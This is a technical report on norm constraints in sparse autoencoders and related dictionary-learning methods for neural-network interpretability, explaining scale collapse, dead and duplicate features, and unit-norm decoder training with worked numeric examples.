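# Norm constraints and feature collapse in sparse dictionary learning for neural networks

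## Sparse dictionaries and the ways their features can collapse

Sparse dictionary learning methods describe each internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which is a long list of directions learned from data. The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used SAEs on language models since about 2023, along with several related methods that connect one part of a network to another.

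Each term in such a sum is a number multiplied by a vector, so shrinking the number and lengthening the vector by the same factor leaves the term unchanged. Training usually penalises the size of the numbers. Unless it also limits the vectors' lengths or includes them in the penalty, the penalty can shrink almost to zero without the sums becoming any sparser. SAE recipes therefore include a norm constraint, which restricts the vectors' lengths, or some substitute for one.

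### Activations, and why two dimensions may hold three features

A neural network turns its input into a succession of lists of numbers, called activations, with each list computed from earlier ones. A list of n activations can be treated as a vector, a point in n-dimensional space. A transformer, the usual type of language model, keeps one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it from layer to layer as a running total called the residual stream. Each layer typically adds to this total twice. Its attention block adds information from other positions in the text. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then expands the vector at each position separately into a wider row of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total until a later layer cancels it, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature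 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes individual neurons poor units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more fit if they can be slightly off perpendicular. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of whatever lies along its neighbours. The interference stays low as long as only a few features are present at a time.

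The smallest case that Shi and colleagues discuss has two features stored in one dimension. For example, one might push a number up and the other push it down. As the two features become rarer, a readout with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. In larger cases, with k features present at once, a single linear map needs a width of nearly k² to read back every combination, whereas sparse optimisation can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

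If superposition is real, a dictionary needs more entries than the activations have dimensions, so researchers make it larger. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mainly covers residual streams of width 512 and 1,024. Later dictionaries are far larger. Shi and colleagues mention one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million ever activate. The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size, so none of these figures counts what the network contains. From here on, "feature" means one learned unit of a dictionary. Many papers use "latent" instead, because it remains to be shown that the learned unit matches anything the network uses.

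### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of two equations and a loss. In the basic form, which *Aligned Training* (2026) gives as background before adopting a different sparsity penalty, they are:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the vector of n network activations, and f holds one number for each of m features, where m is larger than n. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, which determines how strongly the feature responds to a given x. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, and the feature contributes f_i times this vector to the reconstruction x̂. The encoder and decoder also add constant biases, b_enc and b_dec. Bricken and colleagues subtract b_dec from x before encoding as well, but changing b_enc could have the same effect. In this field, "activation" can mean either an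 entry of x (a network activation) or the number f_i (a feature's activation).

The loss uses two measures of a vector's size, the L2 and L1 norms, and nearly every evaluation uses a third, L0. The L2 or Euclidean norm is the vector's ordinary length, so for (3, 4) it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In this report, "norm" without a qualifier always means the L2 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 7 for the same vector. Feature activations are never negative, so their L1 norm is just their sum. L0 is the number of nonzero entries, which is 2 in this example. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a vector doesn't change its L0.) The L0 of a dictionary on some input is therefore the number of features active on that input, and papers usually report the average. The coefficient λ sets how large an increase in reconstruction error a given reduction in L1 can offset.

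One pass through a very small SAE shows the parts at work. Let x = (3, 4), let b_dec be zero, and let the dictionary have three features:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Encoder bias | Decoder vector | W_enc x + b_enc | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 4 |

For feature 3 the sum is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4. The other two sums are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and f = (0, 0, 4). The decoder multiplies the third decoder vector by 4, which gives x̂ = (2.4, 3.2). This differs from x by (0.6, 0.8), so the squared error is 1. We use λ = 2, a large value, to keep the arithmetic simple. The loss is then 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

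Other activations would have reproduced x exactly. Features 1 and 2 could do so with activations of 3 and 4, at a loss of 2 × 7 = 14, and feature 3 could do so alone with an activation of 5, at a loss of 10. The L1 term therefore gives the one-feature description a lower loss than the two-feature one, as intended, but it also gives an activation of 4 a lower loss than the correct value of 5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, treat this second effect, shrinkage, as an unwanted bias of the method.

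The encoder's odd-looking values keep overlapping features from interfering with each other. On the input (1, 0), feature 3 receives 0.6 through its overlap with feature 1, but its bias of −1 keeps it inactive, so feature 1 reconstructs the input alone. If feature 1's encoder vector were (1, 0), the same as its decoder vector, its activation on the input (3, 4) would be 3, adding a spurious contribution to the reconstruction. Its actual encoder vector avoids this by tilting away from feature 3. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in trained SAEs, where features with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors offset from each other in a way that reduced crosstalk. In Neel Nanda's independent replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

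A single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold is a crude way to find a sparse description. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, and classical dictionary learning uses an iterative search for every input. Bricken and colleagues preferred the cruder method partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features the network itself cannot access. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues point out that later proponents of the argument did not test it empirically.

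The goal is to keep the number of active features (the L0 norm) small, but training penalises the L1 norm instead because L0 has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow. L0 stays the same when an activation falls from 4 to 3.9, and jumps when one falls from 0.001 to 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this as their reason for using L0 only to evaluate SAEs. The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation, however small the activation, so its gradient doesn't vanish as a feature weakens, and a feature that contributes little to the reconstruction ends up at exactly zero. The substitution is older than SAEs. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) presents L1 as a relaxation of L0 in sparse coding, which it applies to images, and caps the length of every dictionary vector at 1. The cap matters because L1 depends on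 the size of activations as well as their number, and their size depends on the length of the decoder vectors.

### Dictionaries that read in one place and write in another

An SAE takes a vector as input and reconstructs the same vector. Three related designs keep the encoder, the sparse activations and the decoder, but change what the encoder takes as input and what the decoder predicts.

A transcoder takes the input of a component, usually an MLP block, and predicts the component's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied transcoders as a way to replace a densely active MLP layer with a wider, sparsely active one. Each feature still has one encoder vector and one decoder vector.

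*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which takes the activations of several layers together as input and reconstructs each layer's activations. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer. A crosscoder can also use several models instead of several layers.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). In a twelve-layer CLT, a feature that reads at layer 3 would have ten decoder vectors. The CLT reconstructs each MLP output from features at that layer and all earlier ones, whereas a standard transcoder uses only features from the same layer (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

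### Five failures that share a name

"Collapse" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), for instance, uses it in connection with units that have died. "Feature collapse" below covers five distinct failures:

1. Scale collapse: activations shrink towards zero while decoder vectors grow, so that the sparsity penalty stops acting.
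2. Dead features: some features never, or almost never, activate.
3. Near-duplicate features: two or more features have almost the same vectors and divide the work of one.
4. A vanishing decoder vector: a feature with several decoder vectors loses one of them, whose length falls to about zero, and no longer writes to that layer or model.
5. Missing intermediate-layer features: a dictionary that spans layers links an early step of a computation straight to a late one and has no features for the steps between.

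Norm constraints directly address only scale collapse, in which activations shrink and decoder vectors grow. This rescaling lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) extends the point from L1 to any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero. Fixing the lengths of the decoder vectors prevents the rescaling.

Dead features have other causes. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with the same architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2, but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper attributes the difference to activations whose mean lies far from zero. If a feature's encoder vector points away from that mean, its dot product with the input plus its bias is negative on every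 input, so the feature is off from the first training step and receives no gradient that could turn it on. Scaling the encoder vector and bias together would not change that sign. The share of dead features also depends on the sparsity setting. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dead features made up 0.17% of the dictionary at sparsity level k = 64, 1.4% at k = 128, and 69.3% at k = 256.

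Fixing dead features takes methods other than norm constraints. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to fit inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Shi and colleagues describe a later method that trains dead features on the leftover reconstruction error and initializes each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. With this method, 7% of the features in a dictionary of 16 million were dead, compared with up to 90% in large dictionaries without such measures. A strict count of dead features can still miss some that are almost never active. Bricken and colleagues also found a cluster of features that activated on about one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and they consider these features effectively dead.

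Reports differ on how common near-duplicate features are. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found almost none, even among live features alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) infers considerable redundancy because decoder vectors have high cosine similarity and second-level dictionaries can describe features as mixtures of more basic ones. Most of this overlap probably falls well short of duplication, which would make the two findings compatible. The answer also depends on whether one compares encoder or decoder vectors. In Nanda's replication, more than half the features were very rarely active and had nearly identical encoder vectors but differing decoder vectors. On one input, 95% of these features activated together.

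The L1 penalty only partly protects against duplicate features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* argues that it suppresses a redundant copy because the copy increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. That holds when the copy's activation is added to the original's, but not when the two copies split the original activation. For example, two copies of feature 3 in the table above, each with an activation of 2, would give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty as the single feature with an activation of 4. A unit-norm constraint would not prevent this either, because all the decoder vectors involved have length 1.

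The remaining two failures can arise only in dictionaries that span layers or models. A feature has collapsed at a layer if it matters there but training has removed its decoder vector. A short decoder vector is often not a failure. Lindsey and colleagues found that most crosscoder features peak in strength at one layer and fade before and after it, which may reflect the network itself. Limiting the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors cannot prevent collapse, because the remaining vectors can reach the limit on their own.

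A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can lose intermediate features by skipping a step in the network's computation. Suppose the network computes B from A at one layer and C from B at a later one. A feature for A can write directly to the later layer, so the CLT reproduces C without a feature for B. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this shortcut in a toy model whose true computation is known. Fixing the norm of A's decoder vectors would not remove the shortcut.

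## Why an unconstrained sparsity penalty can be driven to zero

An SAE can undergo scale collapse, with activations shrinking as decoder vectors grow, because of a simple property of ReLU.

### Rescaling a feature

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). If z is negative, both sides are zero, and if z is positive, both equal cz. (A negative c breaks the rule: ReLU(−1 × 3) is 0, but −1 × ReLU(3) is −3.)

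Take one feature with encoder vector w, encoder bias b, decoder vector d and activation f. Divide w and b by c, and multiply d by c. The new activation is

ReLU((w/c)·x + b/c) = ReLU(w·x + b)/c = f/c

and the feature's contribution to the reconstruction is

(f/c)(cd) = fd,

exactly as before. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the same on every input. L0 doesn't change either, because f/c is positive whenever f is. Nor does the inner product w·d, which *Aligned Training* uses to judge how well a feature's encoder and decoder match.

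The bias has to shrink by the same factor as the encoder vector. In the small SAE above, feature 3 received 5 from its encoder vector and −1 from its bias, giving an activation of 4. Dividing only the encoder vector by 100 would give 0.05 − 1, which is negative, so the feature would switch off. Dividing both by 100 gives 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, a hundredth of the original activation.

Here is the same operation on a feature with an activation of 6 and a decoder vector of length 1, again with λ = 2:

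| c | Activation | Decoder norm | Length of contribution | L0 | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 100 | 6 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.012 |

At c = 100 the penalty is a hundredth of what it was, for a description that is no sparser.

Each feature can have its own positive scaling factor c. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) states that these separate rescalings leave every feature's contribution unchanged, along with the paper's measure of how much pairs of features interact in the reconstruction. A dictionary with 131,072 features therefore has 131,072 independent scales that the reconstruction error does not determine.

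The problem predates SAEs. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) notes that lengthening the dictionary vectors and shrinking the coefficients to match always lowers an L1 criterion, and concludes that dictionary learning needs a scaling constraint. *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) makes the same point about minimising encoding cost within an error tolerance, where arbitrarily long vectors make the cost arbitrarily small and the problem trivial. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on having a learned encoder. It is arguably worse in methods that search for the best coefficients on each input, because their coefficients shrink as soon as the dictionary vectors lengthen, whereas an SAE's encoder has to learn the smaller weights.

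### A loss with no minimum

Let R be an SAE's average squared error and S its average sum of activations. Rescaling every feature by the same c gives

loss(c) = R + λS/c.

The second term decreases as c increases but never reaches zero, so the loss approaches R without reaching it.

The loss therefore has no minimum, because for any setting of the weights, another gives a lower loss. If any feature is active on an appreciable share of inputs, S is positive, and doubling c lowers the loss. If no feature is ever active, the SAE outputs the constant b_dec for every input, and any dictionary that reconstructs better than a constant has a lower loss after enough rescaling. The greatest lower bound on the loss is the smallest reconstruction error the architecture could achieve with no sparsity penalty. Training can approach this bound only by letting decoder norms grow without limit.

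For a large enough dictionary, that bound is zero, and even a useless dictionary can approach it. One example has two features for each network activation, one that copies its positive part and one that copies its negative part, so a layer of width 512 needs 1,024 features. The reconstruction is perfect, but up to 512 features are active at once, and they provide no information beyond the original activations. Rescaling then brings the L1 penalty as close to zero as desired.

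The bound is also the same for every positive λ. An SAE with coefficient λ and decoder vectors c times as long has the same loss as the original SAE with coefficient λ/c, so what matters is λ relative to the decoder norms. The three descriptions of x = (3, 4) from the earlier example show the effect, with λ = 2 throughout:

| Description | Loss with decoder norms of 1 | Loss with decoder norms of 100 |
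|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 alone, contributing a length of 4 | 9 | 1.08 |
| Feature 3 alone, contributing a length of 5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Features 1 and 2, contributing 3 and 4 | 14 | 0.14 |

With long decoder vectors, the underestimate no longer has the lowest loss, which is an improvement. But the advantage of using one feature instead of two has dropped from 4 to 0.04, so a small difference in reconstruction error could outweigh it. Decoder vectors of unequal length can even reverse this advantage. If only features 1 and 2 have decoder vectors of length 100, the two-feature description has a loss of 0.14, while the best one-feature description still has a loss of 9.

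### What happens in training

Since the L1 penalty charges λ per unit of activation, the price per unit of *contribution* is λ divided by the decoder norm. Consider a single feature that could usefully contribute a length p along its decoder direction. If it contributes g instead, the part of the loss that depends on it is

(p − g)² + λg/‖d‖,

which is smallest at g = p − λ/(2‖d‖), or at g = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, p = 1 and a decoder norm of 1, the best contribution is 0.5. This is the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use to illustrate shrinkage. With a decoder norm of 100 the best contribution is 0.995.

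The same formula sets the cutoff below which a feature should stay off. At λ = 1, the cutoff is p = 0.5 for a decoder norm of 1 and p = 0.005 for a norm of 100. As decoder vectors lengthen, features with smaller contributions become worth activating. The sparsity penalty has less effect, and the solution can become dense, because minimising reconstruction error alone does not generally favour leaving most features off.

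This means that the effect of λ depends on the decoder norms. Two runs with the same λ but decoder norms of 1 and 10 are under very different sparsity pressure, and a researcher who raises λ to get a sparser dictionary may also get longer decoder vectors. Activation sizes also stop being comparable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that setting a feature to 1 in two dictionaries may not be the same size of intervention, and asks that comparisons record decoder norms. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics problems, describes the scale as spread across encoder weights, decoder vectors and activations. It fixes the decoder norms so that a larger activation always means a larger contribution.

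None of this proves that a particular training run will collapse. The absence of a minimum is a fact about the loss function, and an optimiser takes a finite number of steps from some starting point. For plain gradient descent with very small steps it is possible to say more, because one quantity tracks the drift of each feature:

rate of change of (‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b²) = 2λ × (the feature's average activation).

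Reconstruction error does not appear in this equation because it is constant along the rescaling direction, which leaves only the penalty. The penalty's effect is never negative, so each feature that ever activates drifts towards a longer decoder vector relative to its encoder weights.

The drift also slows over time, because activations shrink as decoder vectors grow longer. If a feature's average contribution stays about the same, its decoder norm eventually grows as the cube root of training time, so reaching a norm of 100 takes about a thousand times as long as reaching 10. Features with larger average contributions drift faster, so rare features would keep shorter decoder vectors and remain under more sparsity pressure than common ones.

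These rates do not predict how a real SAE will behave, because researchers usually train with Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately, and because the learning rate, the initial norms and the length of the run all affect how far the norms grow. A run may well stop far from the limit, but even growth in the norms from 1 to 10 cuts the effective λ by a factor of ten.

### Other penalties and deeper decoders

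*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* argues that replacing L1 with any of the other usual approximations to L0 doesn't keep an unconstrained penalty from being driven to zero. Given a linear decoder W and an input, the activations z* that minimize squared error will in general have mostly entries that are not close to zero. Multiplying z* by a small number α and dividing W by α leaves their product, and therefore the error, unchanged, but brings every activation close to zero. Any smooth penalty h(z) with its minimum at zero must then be close to that minimum.

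"Smooth" is used loosely here, since L1 has a kink at zero. The argument depends on continuity at zero, meaning that the penalty approaches its value at zero as activations approach zero. L1 meets this condition, but exact L0 does not, because it gives the same penalty to an activation of 0.000001 as to one of 6.

The paper notes that adding nonlinear layers to the decoder generally doesn't remove the ambiguity. The decoder's first layer starts by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, so dividing that matrix by α cancels the shrinkage and leaves the inputs to all later layers unchanged.

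The paper's own formulation prevents this by also penalizing the squared size of the decoder weights, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite rescaling factor. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 6 when its decoder norm is 1, and let λ = 2 with a coefficient of 0.001 on the squared decoder norm. If the decoder vector is multiplied by c and the activation is divided by c, the two penalties sum to 12/c + 0.001c², which is lowest at c ≈ 18. Doubling the coefficient on the squared norm moves the minimum to about 14. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a similar term for both encoder and decoder weights, using either their absolute values or their squares.

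Such a term stops the runaway growth, but the decoder norm, and therefore the effective strength of the sparsity penalty, now depends on two coefficients that have to be tuned together. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* makes the related criticism that constraining the norms or keeping only the k largest activations replaces one hyperparameter with another.

### Which penalties depend on scale

Rescaling reduces some of these penalties more than others. The next table shows the values of several penalties for one activation before and after rescaling by 100. All logarithms are natural.

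| Penalty on an activation f | f = 6 | f = 0.06 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: f | 6 | 0.06 | 100-fold |
| Square root: √f | 2.45 | 0.245 | 10-fold |
| tanh(f) | 1.00 | 0.060 | 17-fold |
| log(1 + f²) | 3.61 | 0.0036 | about 1,000-fold |
| log(f + 0.01), measured from its value at f = 0 | 6.40 | 1.95 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 if f exceeds 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | complete |
| Exact L0 | 1 | 1 | none |

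Tanh is nearly flat for large activations, so halving an activation of 6 lowers the penalty by less than 0.005. The incentive to rescale is therefore weak at first and becomes strong only once activations are around 1 or below. The two logarithmic penalties behave differently because one is almost flat near zero and the other is steepest there, though the latter still falls to 0.058 after a rescaling by 10,000.

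A sparsity penalty of fᵖ with p below 1 is less sensitive to rescaling when p is smaller. Rescaling by c divides the penalty by cᵖ, so at p = 0.1 a hundredfold rescaling lowers it by a factor of only 1.6. *Aligned Training* tests p-annealing, which moves p towards zero during training. By this calculation, the benefit of rescaling should shrink as training goes on, though it disappears only at p = 0, where the penalty becomes exact L0.

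In the signal processing paper *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) check fifteen measures against six properties they think a measure of sparsity should have. One is scale invariance, which means that multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number leaves the measure unchanged, just as making everyone ten times richer leaves inequality unchanged. L1, tanh, log(1 + f²) and the count above a threshold are not scale-invariant. Exact L0 is, as are the ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm, the Hoyer measure (a normalised version of that ratio) and the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality.

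A sparsity measure that is unchanged when all coefficients are multiplied by the same number is still not enough for an SAE, because an SAE can rescale each feature separately. For example, if two features have activations of 3 and 4, the ratio of their L1 norm to their L2 norm is 7/5 = 1.4, while a single active feature would have a ratio of 1. If the second feature's decoder vector becomes 100 times longer and its activation 100 times smaller, the activations are 3 and 0.04, and the ratio drops to about 1.01. The activations now look almost perfectly sparse by this measure, but both features contribute exactly what they did before. The same rescaling also makes the activations look sparser under the Hoyer measure and the Gini index.

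*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) avoids this by applying a Hoyer-type measure to one feature's activations across many inputs, instead of to many features' activations on one input. These activations all share the same factor c, which cancels in the ratio of norms. Ignoring a learned offset that the paper also subtracts, a feature with activations of 6, 0, 0 and 0 on four inputs gets the lowest possible penalty, 0, and one with an activation of 6 on all four gets the highest, 1. Dividing every activation by 100 changes neither score. However, the measure rewards features for activating selectively across inputs, which doesn't ensure that few features are active on each input, because selective features could still tend to activate together.

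Exact L0 counts the active features on each input, and rescaling features separately cannot change that count. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* shows that an SAE trained with exact L0 needs no penalty on its weights. As the sparsity coefficient becomes small, the problem becomes finding the fewest active features that still give perfect reconstruction. The paper calls this infeasible to optimise because L0 has no useful gradient. Even a successful search would leave the decoder norms undetermined, since the loss would be the same at every scale. The final norms would depend on the initialisation and the path of training, so they would give no information about the network.

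## Fixing every decoder vector at unit length

If every decoder vector must have length 1, a feature's activation can't shrink unless its contribution to the reconstruction shrinks too, so rescaling no longer lowers the L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with this constraint, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed them. Controlling these lengths is a much older idea that comes from work on images.

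### From image coding to language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 sparse coding model describes small patches of natural images as sums of a few learned patterns. It controls scale by setting a target for how much each coefficient, or activation, varies. Training lengthens a coefficient's dictionary vector when the coefficient varies more than the target and shortens it when the coefficient varies less. This gain control reverses scale collapse, because when coefficients shrink below the target, their vectors shorten and the coefficients have to grow again.

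Dictionary learning methods commonly limit each decoder vector to a length of at most 1. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* states this constraint, but its training procedure sets every length to exactly 1. Under an L1 penalty, the two rules have the same optimum. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 0.5 and an activation of 8. Doubling the vector and halving the activation leaves the feature's contribution unchanged but lowers the penalty from 8λ to 4λ. The same rescaling lowers the penalty for any feature that activates and has a vector shorter than 1, so at the optimum all such features have vectors of length 1. The decoder vector of a feature that never activates can have any length, since it affects neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

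The two rules can still behave differently during training. The cutoff below which a feature should stay off is λ/(2‖d‖), so under the "at most 1" rule, a feature whose decoder vector has length 0.1 has a cutoff ten times as high as one with length 1. Setting all lengths to 1 gives every feature the same cutoff from the first step. The "at most 1" rule, however, suits classical methods, which alternate between finding the coefficients and updating the dictionary. Vectors of length at most 1 form a convex set, unlike vectors of length exactly 1, so the dictionary update is a convex problem when the coefficients are fixed. An SAE learns its encoder and decoder together, which is not a convex problem under either rule.

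### The training step

Most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With a unit-norm decoder, one training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss on a batch of inputs, and the gradient g for each decoder vector d.
2. Remove the part of g parallel to d, replacing g with g − (g·d)d.
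3. Update the weights with Adam.
4. Divide each decoder vector by its length.

AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights* describes open-source code that follows this order. Step 4 is enough to enforce the constraint, and Bricken and colleagues at first omitted step 2. With plain gradient descent, step 2 would make little difference because dividing by the length already removes the parallel part of the gradient. Costa and Tolooshams show that after a small plain step of size η, this division gives d − η(g − (g·d)d), apart from terms of order η².

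However, Adam's running averages include the part of the gradient parallel to the decoder vector, which step 4 later cancels. The L1 penalty keeps activations below the values that would reconstruct best, so a longer decoder vector would improve the reconstruction. Once a feature's activations have settled at their optimum, the parallel part always favours lengthening the vector, and its size is λ times the feature's average activation.

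For example, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (−1, −0.5). The part of g parallel to d is (−0.6, −0.8), and removing it leaves (−0.4, 0.3). Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.01, in the direction opposite to its gradient.

| | Without step 2 | With step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient passed to Adam | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Decoder vector after Adam's update | (0.61, 0.81) | (0.61, 0.79) |
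| Its length | 1.014 | 0.998 |
| Change of direction after step 4 | 0.11° | 0.80° |

Without step 2, most of the update lengthens the vector, and step 4 then undoes that lengthening. The effect is usually smaller than in this example. Bricken and colleagues report only a "small but real reduction in total loss" from removing the parallel part, without giving its size. They place it last in a list of training changes sorted roughly by importance, and they say they did not run rigorous ablations, which are tests that remove one change at a time. The evidence for step 2 is therefore weak, but the step takes little computation.

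The right-hand column also shows why step 4 is still needed. The gradient passed to Adam is exactly perpendicular to d, but the vector ends up 0.2% shorter because Adam rescales each weight separately, which changes the direction of the update. The AI Safety Foundation attributes the drift to momentum, because Adam's running average includes earlier gradients that were perpendicular to the vector's earlier direction but not to its current one. The length would drift even with plain gradient descent, since a perpendicular step slightly lengthens a vector, by Pythagoras' theorem. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps, enough for tiny changes to add up.

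The constraint also applied when they reset dead features, so they gave each one a new decoder vector by scaling a badly reconstructed input to length 1. The matching encoder vector has no fixed length, and they set its length to a fifth of the average among live features so that the new feature would fire weakly at first. They also cleared Adam's running averages for the replaced weights.

### Weight normalisation

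Weight normalisation produces unit-length vectors without a correction after each step. The optimiser stores an unrestricted vector v and a length s, and the network uses

w = s v/‖v‖.

With s fixed at 1, this is a unit-norm decoder, and the 2021 paper describes its own procedure as a special case of weight normalisation. The value of s has to stay fixed because a trainable s would be the decoder norm, and scale collapse would be possible again.

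Both methods allow the same decoder vectors but approach them by different steps. Writing d for v/‖v‖ and g for the gradient with respect to d, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to v as

(g − (g·d)d)/‖v‖.

The gradient now has no part parallel to v, so step 2 is unnecessary. But every plain gradient step is perpendicular to v, so it makes v slightly longer, and a longer v changes direction more slowly. Under plain gradient descent, the angle v turns per step is proportional to 1/‖v‖², so a vector of length 10 turns a hundredth as fast as one of length 1 with the same g. Features with large gradients slow down soonest. The projection method avoids this slowdown because step 4 restores the length each time.

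### What the constraint did for an image model

The 2021 paper tested the constraint on a sparse coding variational autoencoder (SVAE). In this model, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each activation instead of a single number. The model draws a value from each distribution, and a linear decoder turns these values into an image. The loss combines reconstruction error with a term that measures how far the distributions are from a fixed prior concentrated near zero. This term replaces an L1 penalty.

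The models had 450 decoder vectors, or filters, and learned to reconstruct 16 × 16 patches of natural images. Two SVAEs both had a reweighted loss and a deeper encoder, but only one had unit-norm filters. The comparison also included a traditional sparse coding model.

| | Sparse coding | SVAE, free norms | SVAE, unit norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on held-out patches | 0.0150 | 0.00875 | 0.00769 |
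| Active filters, out of 450 | not reported | 154 | 374 |

The 296 inactive filters in the unconstrained model looked like noise and had extremely small norms. With the constraint, most filters became small striped patches, like the patterns that traditional sparse coding finds and that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to. The 76 that remained inactive mostly encoded single pixels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only 7 filters in the unconstrained model had large norms, and even those looked noisy. The constrained model's filters looked like pen strokes.

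The counts of active filters should be treated with some caution because they depend on an activity threshold of 0.5, which the paper describes in one place as a standard deviation and in another as the largest activity on any image. A fixed activation threshold is also an odd way to compare these two models, since a filter with a free norm can make the same contribution with a larger or smaller activation. Still, the filters' appearance and tiny norms support the overall finding. The paper was a course project, and the spread it reports for errors comes from repeated sampling, not repeated training runs.

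This experiment is evidence about unused features more than about scale collapse. An SVAE is already partly protected from scale collapse because its loss penalises distributions that are much narrower than the prior. Dividing every activation by c narrows the distributions by the same factor, which adds a term proportional to log c to the loss. Once c is large enough, shrinking the activations further raises the loss.

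In the unconstrained SVAE, most filters fell out of use. The paper suggests that a few filters may have received most of the gradient, leaving the rest undertrained. Another possible explanation is that an unconstrained model can ignore a filter with almost no increase in loss. The filter's activation can follow the prior regardless of the image, and if the filter's length is nearly zero, the resulting random values barely affect the reconstruction. If its length were fixed at 1, those values would add noise to the reconstruction.

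This second explanation wouldn't apply to an ordinary SAE, which doesn't draw its activations at random. *PhysSAE* reports no dead features in 54 SAEs with unit-norm decoders, but those were small dictionaries of 512 features, with 77 to 141 active on an average input. Bricken and colleagues had to reset dead features under the same constraint.

### A common unit for activations

With unit-norm decoder vectors, a feature's activation equals the length of its contribution. This matters when researchers rank features by activation or steer a network, which means changing its behaviour by adding a multiple of a decoder vector to its hidden state. If one decoder vector has length 1 and another has length 100, adding 5 times each moves the hidden state by 5 and 500 respectively. *PhysSAE* subtracts a chosen multiple of a feature's contribution directly from the hidden state, and gives this intervention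 as a reason for encoding all the scale in the activations.

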